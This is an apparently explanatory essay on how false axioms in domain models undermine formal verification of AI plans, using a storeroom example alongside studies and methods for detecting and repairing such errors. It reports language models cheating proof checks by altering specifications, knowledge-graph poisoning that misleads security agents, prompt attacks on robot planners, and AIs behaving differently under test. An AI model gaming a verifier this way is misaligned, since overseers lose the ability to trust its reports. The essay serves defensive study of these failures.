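On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her nearly six seconds before the impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. The false axiom was

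pedestrian(x) → at-crossing(x)

The wrong label also affected path prediction. The software predicted an object's path partly from its class and its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Its predictions also kept unknown objects where they were. As a result, for much of the time it failed to predict that a woman walking steadily across the road would end up in front of the car.

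The board named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management. As in Warsaw, the false axiom was one of several causes.

### Passing the test and failing the task

These cases don't show how often such errors occur. People know about the accidents because somebody died or a war seemed close, and about the other errors because somebody looked for them. Fonseca and colleagues studied three systems and knew of only one earlier study of this kind, which had found 11 bugs in a verified compiler. The 291 corrections in *Formal Conjectures* amount to 3.8% of its current statements, but nobody knows how many errors remain. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose a set of programs that passed their checks, run them all in real use and count the failures.

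Robotics would be a natural place to do this, because AI agents now write, test and repair many robot programs. But *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, reports that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also works on a real robot. Every physical trial takes robot time, while a simulator can run a program from fifty starting positions without using the hardware. The best available evidence is therefore about errors in the tests themselves.

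Some of these errors are in the definition of success. In an example that Li and colleagues put together from several systems, a robot has to place a coffee pot on a stove. If the test only checks whether the pot left the table, a program that lifts the pot and drops it on the floor will pass. A test can also wrongly fail a program. The survey cites an analysis of failed attempts, about a quarter of which involved a success condition that was missing from the robot's instructions or contradicted them. That analysis looked only at failures, so it could not find programs that had passed a faulty test.

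Other errors occur when a vision model judges from images of the scene whether the robot succeeded. In a comparison of 13 such judges, the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the shares of successes and failures it recognised. Suppose a judge recognises 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Of 1,000 attempts, it would accept 77 of the 100 successes and 207 of the 900 failures, so almost three quarters of the accepted attempts would be failures. An agent that keeps rewriting its program until the judge approves would be especially likely to end up with a failure that the judge accepted.

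A formal check of the plan doesn't close this gap, because it usually covers a different part of the task. Kim and colleagues warn that a robot with a valid plan can still move unsafely or mishandle an object in a way it can't recover from. They find that formal support is weak for long tasks in which the robot grips, pushes or inserts things. A robot in the storeroom could follow plan P in the right order, with every precondition satisfied, and still crush the acid container in its gripper.

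## When someone tampers with the ontology

A clerk can delete the acid label on c1 by accident, but someone who wants plan Q to pass could also delete it on purpose. Submitting a bad plan wouldn't work, because the validator would reject it. Altering the validator might work, but the validator is a fixed program, so a company can block changes to it. The list of containers, however, changes with every delivery, so many people and programs need permission to edit it.

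Once the label is gone, a sound checker accepts plan Q, and people trust the verdict because they know the checker is sound. The false entry also affects every later plan that involves c1, whereas a bad plan does its damage once.

*Adversarial Planning* (2022) studies an adversary who changes the world instead of its description, so that a plan becomes inefficient or its goal unreachable. In some domains this worked in 60% to 95% of cases, provided the adversary knew the planner's goal and state. In the storeroom, such an attacker might lock cabinet k2, and the worker would notice because she couldn't finish plan P. If somebody deletes the acid label instead, she may not notice, because she can carry out every step of plan Q exactly as the model predicts.

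### Who can change what

A checker's verdict depends on information from many people. Permissions differ between companies, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| What the verdict depends on | Storeroom example | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | c1 is an acid | Clerks, and programs that import stock data |
| Action definitions | What move requires and changes | Engineers, and suppliers of robots or software tools |
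| Rules | No acid and base in one cabinet | The safety officer, and whoever formalises her rules |
| Source documents | Delivery notes and safety data sheets | Suppliers and other outsiders |
| Sensor readings | Whether k2 is locked | Anyone with access to the sensor or its network |
| The translator | A language model that turns documents into logic | Its provider, and whoever writes its instructions |

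Outsiders who can't edit the ontology still have some influence through the source documents. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) tested this on Microsoft GraphRAG, a system in which a language model extracts a graph of facts from documents and uses it to answer questions. Small changes to the documents' wording damaged the graph and cut answer accuracy from 95% to 50%. In a similar system, LightRAG, accuracy fell from 90% to 45%. These were tests of question answering, but a language model that writes PDDL from delivery notes depends on its source text in the same way.

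### When the planner helps write the rules

A language model that proposes plans may also have drafted the rules for judging them. It can then get a plan accepted by weakening a rule, even without intending to deceive. If developers reward a model during training whenever a verifier accepts its work, the training reinforces anything that leads to acceptance, including weakening the rules.

The evidence comes from program verification. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), researchers had language models add proofs to programs and found that the models cheated most often by changing the specification. In one example, the model turned the conditions it had to prove into conditions it could assume. Smaller models were especially prone to this, and training on such proofs would have made the cheating more frequent. The researchers therefore fingerprint each function's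 specification before and after the model's work, and discard the result if the fingerprints differ.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built a similar check into the training itself. Their scoring makes cheating worse than an honest failure:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A verified program with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
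| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A verified program with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| A program that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

In one training episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier then reported that everything was proved. The separate check caught the assumption, so the model lost points instead of earning the full bonus.

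Protecting a specification from changes doesn't help if it was too weak to begin with. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned the full reward with programs that satisfied the formal specification but didn't solve the intended task. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) treats writing a good specification and protecting it from the model as separate requirements.

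*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) compares how well specifications from different sources help a model fix real software faults. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the faults without a formal specification. It did no better when it wrote its own specification and verified against it, but a correct specification from the researchers raised the rate to 95.1%. Roughly half of the model's own specifications failed an audit, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour. The process that produced the researchers' specifications had access to the correct solution, so an ordinary engineer's specifications might help less.

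The reference manual for Lean recommends treating unreviewed proofs from AI systems as possibly malicious. In high-risk cases, a person should write the theorem in a file that the prover can't change. A separate program then builds the proof in an isolated environment and checks that it proves exactly that theorem. For a plan, the protected file would have to contain the domain model, the starting facts, the goal and the rule, since a planner could get plan Q accepted by changing any of them.

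### False facts in a graph of 42 million nodes

In May 2026, researchers from Microsoft, the University of New South Wales in Canberra and two other organisations published *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that rely on a tampered source of facts. The source was a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. Its 42 million nodes described a large body of software, including which functions call which others. The researchers added 19 false nodes in five scenarios, changed an existing record in a sixth, and removed the false nodes afterwards.

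In the main scenario, the tampered graph listed a function that cleans users' input before the program passes it to a database, but the program had no such function. Cleaning the input prevents SQL injection, an attack in which the input contains commands for the database. Before the tampering, an agent replied that it couldn't confirm any protection. Afterwards, it found the false function in the graph and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

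The researchers then gave nine models 30 trials each. They told each model to consult the graph and asked a yes-or-no question: was the program protected? One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in all 269 others. Six of these answers, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, included caveats, and the researchers had at first classified them as mixed. The tool returned the same prepared answer to every query, so the size of the graph could not affect the results. A repeat with a live database gave similar results.

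Three of the models also received an open request to analyse the program's security:

| Model | Accepted the claim, yes-or-no question | Accepted the claim, open request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55.2% |

According to Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, the models hedged when nobody asked them for a verdict. The lower figures therefore don't mean that the models recognised the false record.

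Whether the three models accepted a false record also depended on its content. They never accepted a cleaning function with an obviously suspicious name, and they seldom recommended dangerous code that the graph presented as an established pattern. But they almost always accepted altered security details for a real function.

The study has no human comparison group, and a security analyst who saw only the same query results might have believed them too. All nine models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

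### What carries over to a solver

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested language-model agents and not theorem provers, solvers or plan validators. Their percentages therefore don't measure how often formal checks fail.

A solver also depends on its premises, and more strictly than a language model does. It accepts every axiom it is given. It treats names as arbitrary symbols, so a suspicious name makes no difference, and it has no general knowledge to check a statement against. A solver would therefore have accepted some of the false records that the language models rejected.

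The models' answers changed with the wording of the question, but that effect doesn't carry over to formulas, because a formula's meaning doesn't depend on how an engineer describes it to a colleague.

A formal proof also makes it easier to find the premises behind a conclusion. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem relies on, although the list doesn't reveal false information inside definitions. Suppose somebody has deleted the acid label and a theorem prover shows that plan Q keeps the rule. Both containers end up in k1 and c2 is a base, so the proof has to use the premise that c1 is not an acid. If applying the closed-world assumption added that premise as an axiom, a reviewer can find it in the list and check the bottle. A language model may also explain its answer, but the explanation may omit facts that influenced the answer.

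If an engineer enters two incompatible reports as axioms, a theorem prover can prove anything. Conflicting information is therefore more dangerous for a prover than for an agent, which can point out the conflict. Somebody has to compare the sources before combining them.

### Read-only access, second sources and warnings

In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied, agents read the graph through a shared connection that also allowed writes. Making this connection read-only would prevent anyone from tampering with the graph through it, whichever model the agent uses. False data could still come from the program that fills the graph or from an administrator.

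Three models also received a second tool that searched the source code and reported that the cleaning function wasn't there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer accepted the false claim in any of their ten trials. GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight valid trials. In most trials, the models pointed out the contradiction or rejected the claim. This result is promising, but the test was small and the second source gave a clear answer. In another experiment, the second source simply had no record of the supposed security work, and an agent dismissed the gap, noting that not all changes leave such a record.

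A second source helps only if the attacker can't change it too. Changing the source code usually requires a colleague's approval, but changing the graph did not. In the storeroom, a chemical test of the bottle would be a good second source, but a delivery note that a clerk copied from the stock file would be useless.

The models' instructions warned them to verify every tool's output independently, but this had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the warning and still accepted the false data. An agent with only one source of information may have no way to follow such an instruction.

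Asking the models to reconsider their answers was no better, unless the request named the suspected record:

| Model | Doubted false data after a general request | Doubted correct data after a general request | Doubted false data after a request naming the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 73.3% | 100% |

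The paper gives no corresponding figures for correct data, so the impressive results in the last column may only reflect a tendency to doubt any record that somebody suggests is a forgery. Someone who already suspects a particular record can also check it directly.

Restricting access and comparing sources would also work for a solver, because both protect the data before solving begins. Warnings have no equivalent for a solver, because it treats every axiom as true.

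### Signatures, records of origin and separate authors

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. *ETDI* (2025) proposes signatures for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects AI agents to tools. The provider signs each tool's definition, including its version number and required permissions, and the agent's software checks the signature before using the tool. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), any change in what the tool does would require a new signature and fresh approval, and a central registry would log changes. Engineers could protect definitions of actions such as "move" in the same way.

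The case for signing domain models so far rests on how signatures work rather than on trials. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest signing the records in a knowledge graph but didn't test it. If the clerk in the storeroom signed each fact separately, someone could delete acid(c1) and the other signatures would still be valid, so she has to sign the whole list. The checker also has to know which version is current, because an old list's signature remains valid. If the clerk herself enters acid as water, her signature will confirm only that she made the entry.

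Provenance records, which state where each piece of data came from, can help people trace such a mistake. The survey *Semantic Web* (2024) describes PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for these records, and ways to attach one record to a group of statements and to sign the group. *Provenance Threat Modeling* (2017) warns that attackers can alter these records too, so they also need protection.

In the graph study, models given a history of changes became suspicious when they saw that the cleaning function had been missing from an earlier version. But when they saw that the details of an existing function had changed, they took it for a normal update and accepted the false claim in 96.6% to 100% of trials. A history would therefore be more useful if somebody checked each change against an independent record of the event behind it. If c1 changes from acid to water, for example, there should be a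 record that someone emptied and refilled it.

Access rules can also limit who may change a statement. *Collaborative ontology sharing and editing* (2013) describes a system in which only the creator of a statement may remove it. In such a system, a second clerk couldn't delete the first clerk's acid label, but an intruder using the first clerk's account could.

The best evidence for separating the planner from the author of the rules comes from RoboGuard, which uses a second language model, out of reach of users' prompts, to write the rules for a robot. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) used manipulative prompts to make the planner propose harmful actions, such as colliding with a person. RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the strongest attacks in simulation from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed every safe task. When attackers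 could see RoboGuard's rules and its map of the surroundings and adapt their prompts, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the protection came from the separation alone.

The attackers could read the map in some of these tests, but they couldn't change it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures. In one of their demonstrations, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no rule against hitting anyone. It added the rule once the robot had detected a person, so an attacker who kept that person off the map would also have stopped RoboGuard from adding the rule.

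## Finding ontology errors and limiting their damage

A person may be missing from a robot's map because an attacker kept her off it or because a technician forgot to add her. The gap in the model is the same, so the same methods can help against both. Some of these methods need only the formal text, while others need outside evidence, such as sensor readings or plans known to be good or bad.

The simplest test is for consistency, in which a solver looks for a situation that makes all the axioms true. It would catch the misplaced axiom that every container is in a cabinet, and the unsat core, which lists the conflicting statements, would include that axiom. The test takes a single query in a small finite model, but in an ontology as large as SUMO the search may never finish. It also can't find a false axiom that is consistent with all the others.

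### Rules that could not have failed

A rule about acids passes vacuously in a model without acids. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM, who verified hardware designs, published an efficient test for vacuous passes in 2001. In their experience, about 20% of formulas passed vacuously when they first ran a model checker on a new design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings.

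*LASA* (2025), which describes a way to use language models to generate security properties for chips, gives the usual definition of vacuity. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some part of it doesn't affect the result. To test a part that occurs only once, the engineer replaces it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. If the harder formula also holds, the part doesn't affect the result.

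The storeroom rule forbids an acid and a base in the same cabinet. Replacing "in the same cabinet" with "true" gives a harder rule, which forbids having an acid and a base in the storeroom at all:

| Model | Plan | Original rule | Harder rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | P | holds | fails | genuine pass |
| acid(c1) deleted | P | holds | holds | vacuous pass |
| acid(c1) deleted | Q | holds | holds | vacuous pass |

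The test detects the deleted label only because the storeroom contains no acid other than c1's. If it also contained a correctly labelled acid, the harder rule would fail again and the test would report a genuine pass, even though plan Q still puts c1's acid next to a base. In a storeroom with hundreds of acids, the test would almost never detect that one label was missing.

Vacuity checking also raises some false alarms. If a plan never puts a base in a cabinet, the acid's location makes no difference to whether the rule holds, but nothing is wrong. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. It adds that under some definitions of vacuity, users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. The basic test needs about one extra run of the model checker for each part of the formula.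 When a part occurs several times, the problem can be co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

Commercial model checkers now test for vacuity as a standard step. According to *Bounded Loops*, no equivalent test exists for the commands and test suites used to decide whether an AI agent has finished its work.

### Damaging the model on purpose

Engineers can also test a model with plans whose correct verdicts they already know. To find out whether they have enough of these plans, they use a software technique called mutation testing, in which they deliberately introduce errors into the model, one line at a time, and see whether any verdict changes.

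Suppose the collection contains plan P, which the validator should accept, and plan Q, which it should reject. It also contains a new plan R, which is P followed by a second move(c1,dock,k1). The validator should reject R because c1 has already left the dock. The storeroom model has nine lines that an engineer can delete: six starting facts, one precondition and two effects.

| Deleted line | P | Q | R | Plan that reveals the damage |
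|---|---|---|---|---|
| acid(c1), base(c2) or cabinet(k1) | accept | accept | reject | Q |
| at(c1,dock) or at(c2,dock) | reject | reject | reject | P |
| Precondition of move | accept | reject | accept | R |
| Effect that deletes the old location | reject | reject | reject | P |
| Effect that adds the new location | accept | accept | reject | Q |
| cabinet(k2) | accept | reject | reject | none |

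The three plans reveal eight of the nine deletions. They don't reveal the deletion of cabinet(k2) because none of them breaks the rule in that cabinet. A fourth plan, which puts both containers in k2, reveals this deletion.

A planner can generate such plans automatically by searching for one that is valid in the original model but not in the damaged one, or the other way round. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) produced their test plans this way in *Told You That Will Not Work*. A person then has to decide which verdict is right, much as someone must when Amazon's service translates a policy several times and the translations disagree.

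Mutation testing measures how well the test plans detect changes to the model, but the original model may still be wrong. If the move action has never had a precondition about locks, an engineer can't delete that precondition to test whether the plans detect its absence. Only a plan with a verdict from the real storeroom can expose the omission, such as a record that a worker tried plan P and couldn't open k2. The whole mutation test for the storeroom takes 27 runs of a fast validator, while collecting reliable verdicts takes more work.

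### Counterexamples that a planner would produce

Sample plans test only a few of the action sequences that a domain model permits. A model checker can search all the permitted sequences for ones that break a safety rule, but it often finds sequences that no planner would return.

*Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) uses a microwave oven to show how a model checker can raise a false alarm about a planning model. Starting the oven with the door open causes an error, so a model checker that looks for errors returns the one-step sequence "start oven". But a planner that has to heat food would close the door first, because the oven doesn't heat anything with the door open. An engineer who tries to eliminate the false alarm may add restrictions that also block useful plans.

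Shrinah and Eder therefore accept a counterexample only if it breaks the rule, reaches the planner's goal and contains no shorter sequence that reaches the goal by itself. If *p* is the safety condition and *g* the goal, the model checker tests the formula

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

A counterexample to this formula is a run that violates *p* at some point and reaches *g* at some point. Shrinah and Eder also change the model so that no action is possible once the goal holds. Otherwise the model checker could return a run that reaches the goal safely and breaks the rule afterwards.

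They tried this on a planning problem about cave diving. The diver has to photograph an underwater location and return to the surface, and must never be inside the cave without a full air tank at hand.

| What the search required | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The diver runs out of air | Swims in with one tank and is stranded |
| She also takes the photograph | Swims in with two tanks, takes the photograph and is stranded |
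| She also returns to the surface | Completes the mission, then dives again and is stranded |
| Nothing happens after she reaches the goal | None |

The last search was exhaustive, so the domain model is safe for this goal and starting state, but a different goal needs a new search. On artificial test models with an early violation, the method explored more states than an ordinary search because it had to continue from the violation to the goal. When there was no violation, the model checker explored fewer states than usual because it could stop at the goal.

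The method doesn't fully enforce the third condition. Suppose the storeroom's goal is only that c1 leaves the dock. The model checker can return a plan that first moves the base c2 to k1 and then moves c1 there too. This plan breaks the rule, but the second move alone would have reached the goal. An engineer therefore has to check each counterexample for superfluous steps. A clean result doesn't need this check, because it also covers plans with detours on the way to the goal. It doesn't cover plans that continue after reaching the goal, as a language model's plan may.

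Goal-constrained verification can reveal that a domain model is too permissive. In the storeroom example, with the original goal of clearing the dock, it would find plan Q or an equivalent, and the engineer would learn that nothing in `move` keeps acids and bases apart. If `acid(c1)` were deleted from the starting facts, it would find no violation, because the model checker takes those facts as given.

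### Planning for several possible models

Sometimes engineers know where their model may be wrong but can't settle the matter in advance. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let them list possible preconditions and effects next to the certain ones. Each possibility has a weight, which is the engineer's estimate of how likely it is to be real. With *K* independent possibilities there are 2ᴷ complete models, and the robustness of a plan π is the total probability of those in which it reaches the goal:

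R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), over all models Dᵢ in which π succeeds

An action whose precondition fails leaves the state unchanged, and the plan continues with the next action.

Suppose the storeroom engineer thinks that move may require the destination cabinet to be unlocked, and may also require the container to have a label. She gives each possibility a weight of one half. At the start, both cabinets are locked and neither container has a label. Actions for unlocking cabinets and labelling containers are available and always work.

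| What move really requires | Probability | Plan P | Unlock both cabinets, then P | Unlock both, label both, then P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Unlocked cabinet | 0.25 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Labelled container | 0.25 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Both | 0.25 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| **Robustness** | | **0.25** | **0.5** | **1** |

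The two moves in plan P succeed or fail together because they are instances of the same action. If their uncertainties were independent, plan P would score only 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. For the same reason, repeating a failed move is pointless, though it might help if the failure were random.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on a transport problem with robots from up to five manufacturers. Each manufacturer's robots had a 70% chance of being unable to load heavy containers, so trying robots from *k* manufacturers succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.3 for one manufacturer and 0.51 for two. With one manufacturer and a required robustness of 0.1, the planner found a 32-step plan in 11 seconds. With five manufacturers and a required robustness of 0.4, it took more than nine minutes to find a 66-step plan. That plan used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have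 been enough.

A robustness of 1 means only that the plan works in every model on the list. If the shelf in k2 is too weak for the container, the last plan in the storeroom table will fail despite its perfect score. The weights are guesses too, and the score is meaningless unless the list contains the real model.

The score also doesn't measure safety. Suppose a base is in k1, and a plan moves it to k2 and then puts an acid in k1. If k2 turns out to be locked, the base stays in k1, and a worker who continues with the next step puts the acid beside it. Under the definition of success, this is a failure to reach the goal, no worse than a plan that does nothing. An engineer can add the safety rule to the definition, but for a dangerous task she should also have the worker stop after any failed step.

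Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020), in *Domain Concretization from Examples*, tried to detect properties that are missing from a robot's model. In their example, a robot delivers objects from a 3D printer, and its model has no concept of temperature. A person demonstrates the task by applying a coolant to a hot object before delivering it. In the robot's model, the coolant is unnecessary, so the demonstration has more steps than the best plan. If the person works efficiently, the model must be missing something. Their program then searches for the smallest additions to the model that explain the demonstrations, and looks for a plan that works in as many of the resulting models as possible.

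This method would miss the storeroom's most dangerous gap. If the model has no predicates for acids and bases, plans P and Q are both valid in it, and each takes two moves. A safety officer who demonstrates plan P therefore gives the program no evidence that anything is missing. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect such gaps without a more revealing demonstration.

### When reality departs from the model

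Comparing the model with what happens while the system is running can also expose errors. Soteria does this for single tool calls by checking each result against the tool's contract. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for machines with continuous motion. The safety proof applies to the real system only if that system fits the model.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller reads the water level *x* and sets the net inflow *f*, and at most ε seconds pass before it does so again. If *m* is the maximum level, the model permits any inflow that satisfies

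−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

At the largest permitted inflow, the level rises by at most (m − x)/ε × ε = m − x before the next reading, so it can't exceed *m*. The same argument applies to every later cycle, which proves the tank safe for any length of time.

ModelPlex automatically derives a monitor from the model and proves the monitor correct. The monitor is a small program that runs every control cycle. It checks whether the model permits the controller's choice and whether the next sensor reading is consistent with the model. The controller itself needs no proof and could be a neural network, because the monitor would reject any choice the model does not permit.

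For example, a tank might hold 100 litres and have a controller that acts at least every two seconds. At 99 litres, the largest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second. The controller chooses this value, so the level should be 99.5 litres after one second. But the sensor reads 99.9, because somebody has left a hose running into the tank. No run of the model leads to this reading, so the monitor starts a fallback action, such as closing the inlet and opening the drain.

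The fallback works only if the deviation has a known limit. If the drain removes one litre per second, the level falls when the hose adds 0.4 litres per second, but when the hose adds two, the tank will overflow whatever the controller does. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible when reality can differ from the model without limit. The monitor can then only trigger the fallback as soon as it detects a difference, and the fallback may fail.

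The fallback also has to start early enough. A hose that delivers 0.4 litres per second can add 0.8 litres before the next reading, so the controller has to treat the tank as full at 99.2 litres. Otherwise, the tank could overflow before the monitor detects the hose.

Later work extended the proofs from the model to the running program. *VeriPhy*, a tool listed on the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, generates verified controller programs, with separate proofs about their arithmetic. A 2019 paper from the same project applied the approach to robots that drive along a series of waypoints.

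A monitor can catch errors that nobody thought of in advance, as long as they affect something a sensor measures. In the storeroom, a camera would show that c2 is still at the dock because k2 is locked, and the worker could stop before the next step. But if the acid label is missing, the camera would show every step of plan Q going as expected until the containers stand side by side. Even a sensor that detects fumes would respond only after the harm had begun. Monitors also need working sensors, and each false alarm interrupts the job.

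### Models that are cautious on purpose

The water-tank model permits a range of inflows and any interval between readings up to ε seconds, and the proof covers all these combinations. A model that allows everything the real system can do is called conservative, and it can be used for a safety proof even if it doesn't describe the system exactly.

An engineer who knows about the hose can include it in the model. If the hose adds between 0 and 0.4 litres per second, the largest permitted inflow becomes (m − x)/ε − 0.4. This reaches zero at 99.2 litres, so the controller keeps the same reserve as before, but the proof now covers the hose and the monitor no longer treats it as an error. However, the controller fills the tank more slowly and never quite to the top, even when nobody uses the hose.

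The same idea helps with c4, the bottle that has lost its label. A cautious engineer would classify it as both an acid and a base. But the storeroom rule applies to any two containers *a* and *b*, including when they are the same container, so c4 would break the rule even if it were alone in a cabinet. The engineer has to restrict the rule to pairs of different containers.

After that correction, c4 conflicts with c1 because it may be a base, and with c2 because it may be an acid. The three containers need three cabinets, but the storeroom has only two, so the solver reports that no plan clears the dock. Somebody then has to find out what is in c4. This delay replaces a hazard that would have gone unnoticed, but if such delays happen every day, people will be tempted to enter a guess to get the work done.

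Caution about one danger can also increase another. In Warsaw, a safeguard against deploying the Airbus's spoilers in flight delayed them on landing, when they were needed. Allowing for a range of behaviours also doesn't account for objects missing from the model.

### Repairing the domain model

Once a plan has failed in the real storeroom, someone has to correct the model. Programs can suggest corrections from examples. An early version, described in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023), used only good plans that the flawed model wrongly rejected. It found a smallest possible repair within a second for every benchmark domain except one.

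Good plans can't reveal that a model permits too much, so the 2025 version by Lin and colleagues also uses bad plans, each marked with the first step that should be impossible. For each plan that gets the wrong verdict, the program finds a set of edits and must make at least one of them. It then looks for the smallest collection with at least one edit from each set, and repeats the process until every plan gets the right verdict. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, but the program repaired almost all the test domains within 100 seconds.

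In two of three hand-made examples, the errors only made the domain more permissive. The program repaired neither of them from good plans alone, but all three completely when it also had bad plans. Random errors in 15 standard domains were harder:

| Average over 15 domains | Good plans only | Good and bad plans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of edits that corrected an error | 70% | 67% |
| Share of errors corrected | 26% | 44% |

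Every repaired domain classified all the supplied plans correctly, yet more than half the errors remained, even when the supplied plans included bad ones. Passing a set of examples is therefore rather weak evidence that a domain model is right.

In the storeroom, for example, suppose the ontology has a predicate for "unlocked", k1 is unlocked and k2 is not, but move has no precondition about locks. A worker tries plan P and fails at the second step. The program can explain the failure by adding any one of at least three preconditions to move: the destination must be unlocked, the container must be an acid, or the container must not be a base. Each allows the first move and forbids the second. The program has no reason to prefer the first explanation, because it treats the predicate names as arbitrary symbols. A record of a worker moving c2 into k1 would rule out the other two.

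Language models can use the names. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, gave 15 language models the flawed versions of 12 of these domains, with and without the sample plans. The best match with the true corrections came from GLM 5.2, which saw only the flawed domain:

| Method | F1 score of the edits | Sample plans with the right verdict |
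|---|---|---|
| Program by Lin and colleagues | 49% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without sample plans | 87% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with sample plans | 82% | 92% |

The best 2025 model reached only 53%, so progress has been quick. But in one domain, Thoughtful, both language models in the table got only 6% of the verdicts right. The benchmark is also public, so the models may have seen the correct domains during training. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest letting a language model rank the possible repairs while a conventional program makes sure that every sample plan gets the right verdict. As far as they report, nobody has built this yet, but it would suit the storeroom example, where a language model would surely rank the explanation about locks highest.

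Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot propose a repair method in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, a paper from the 2026 planning conference ICAPS. The method can remove conditions and effects or add effects, but it can't add a missing precondition, so it couldn't repair the storeroom's move action. *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, by Sheng and Bercher, from the same conference, points out that a finite list of plans can't express a requirement on infinitely many plans, and proposes stating such requirements in temporal logic. An engineer could then require that no plan allowed by the repaired model puts an acid beside a base.

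When several repairs fit the evidence, a system can also keep them all and postpone the choice. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) tested this on 24 simulated two-stage devices, in which each stage accepts some settings and rejects others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed one repair for each stage. The system gave half the weight to that proposal and divided the other half equally among all repairs that fitted the observations. This lowered costs by 2.14% compared with trusting the proposal alone.

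The system can also pay for a test before it acts. In one task, its safest option was a backup that cost 8. It estimated a 27.8% chance that the second stage would accept a certain setting, in which case the expected cost would drop to 3.41. A test cost 1, so testing first would cost on average

1 + 0.278 × 3.41 + 0.722 × 8 ≈ 7.72

This was slightly less than 8, so the system ran the test. The stage accepted the setting, and the task cost 4.25, including the test.

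If the system also learned from its ordinary work, giving equal weight to all the repairs that fit was more efficient than favouring the language model's proposal. The efficiency gains in these experiments are small, and the simulated devices always had a backup that worked. In the storeroom, trying the handle of k2 before picking up a container is a similarly easy test. Once an acid and a base have mixed, there is no comparable backup, so the worker has to identify an unknown bottle before she moves it.

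## Whether a verified world model could make advanced AI safe

The storeroom model has only a few lines, and anyone with the storeroom keys can check most of them in an afternoon. Some researchers want similar proofs for far more capable AI systems, whose actions could affect whole industries. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

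### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. This evidence, which other people can check, may be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. In the formula D, π ⊢ N, the world model is D, the AI's output is π and the specification is N. Nobody has to understand how the AI works inside, because the verifier can check the AI's output, much as a validator checks a plan.

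Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't give enough assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

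By their definition, the world model has to cover "all potential future effects" that matter to the specification. They rank ways of meeting this demand by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that proposes causal models, which people test against known scientific ones |
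| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
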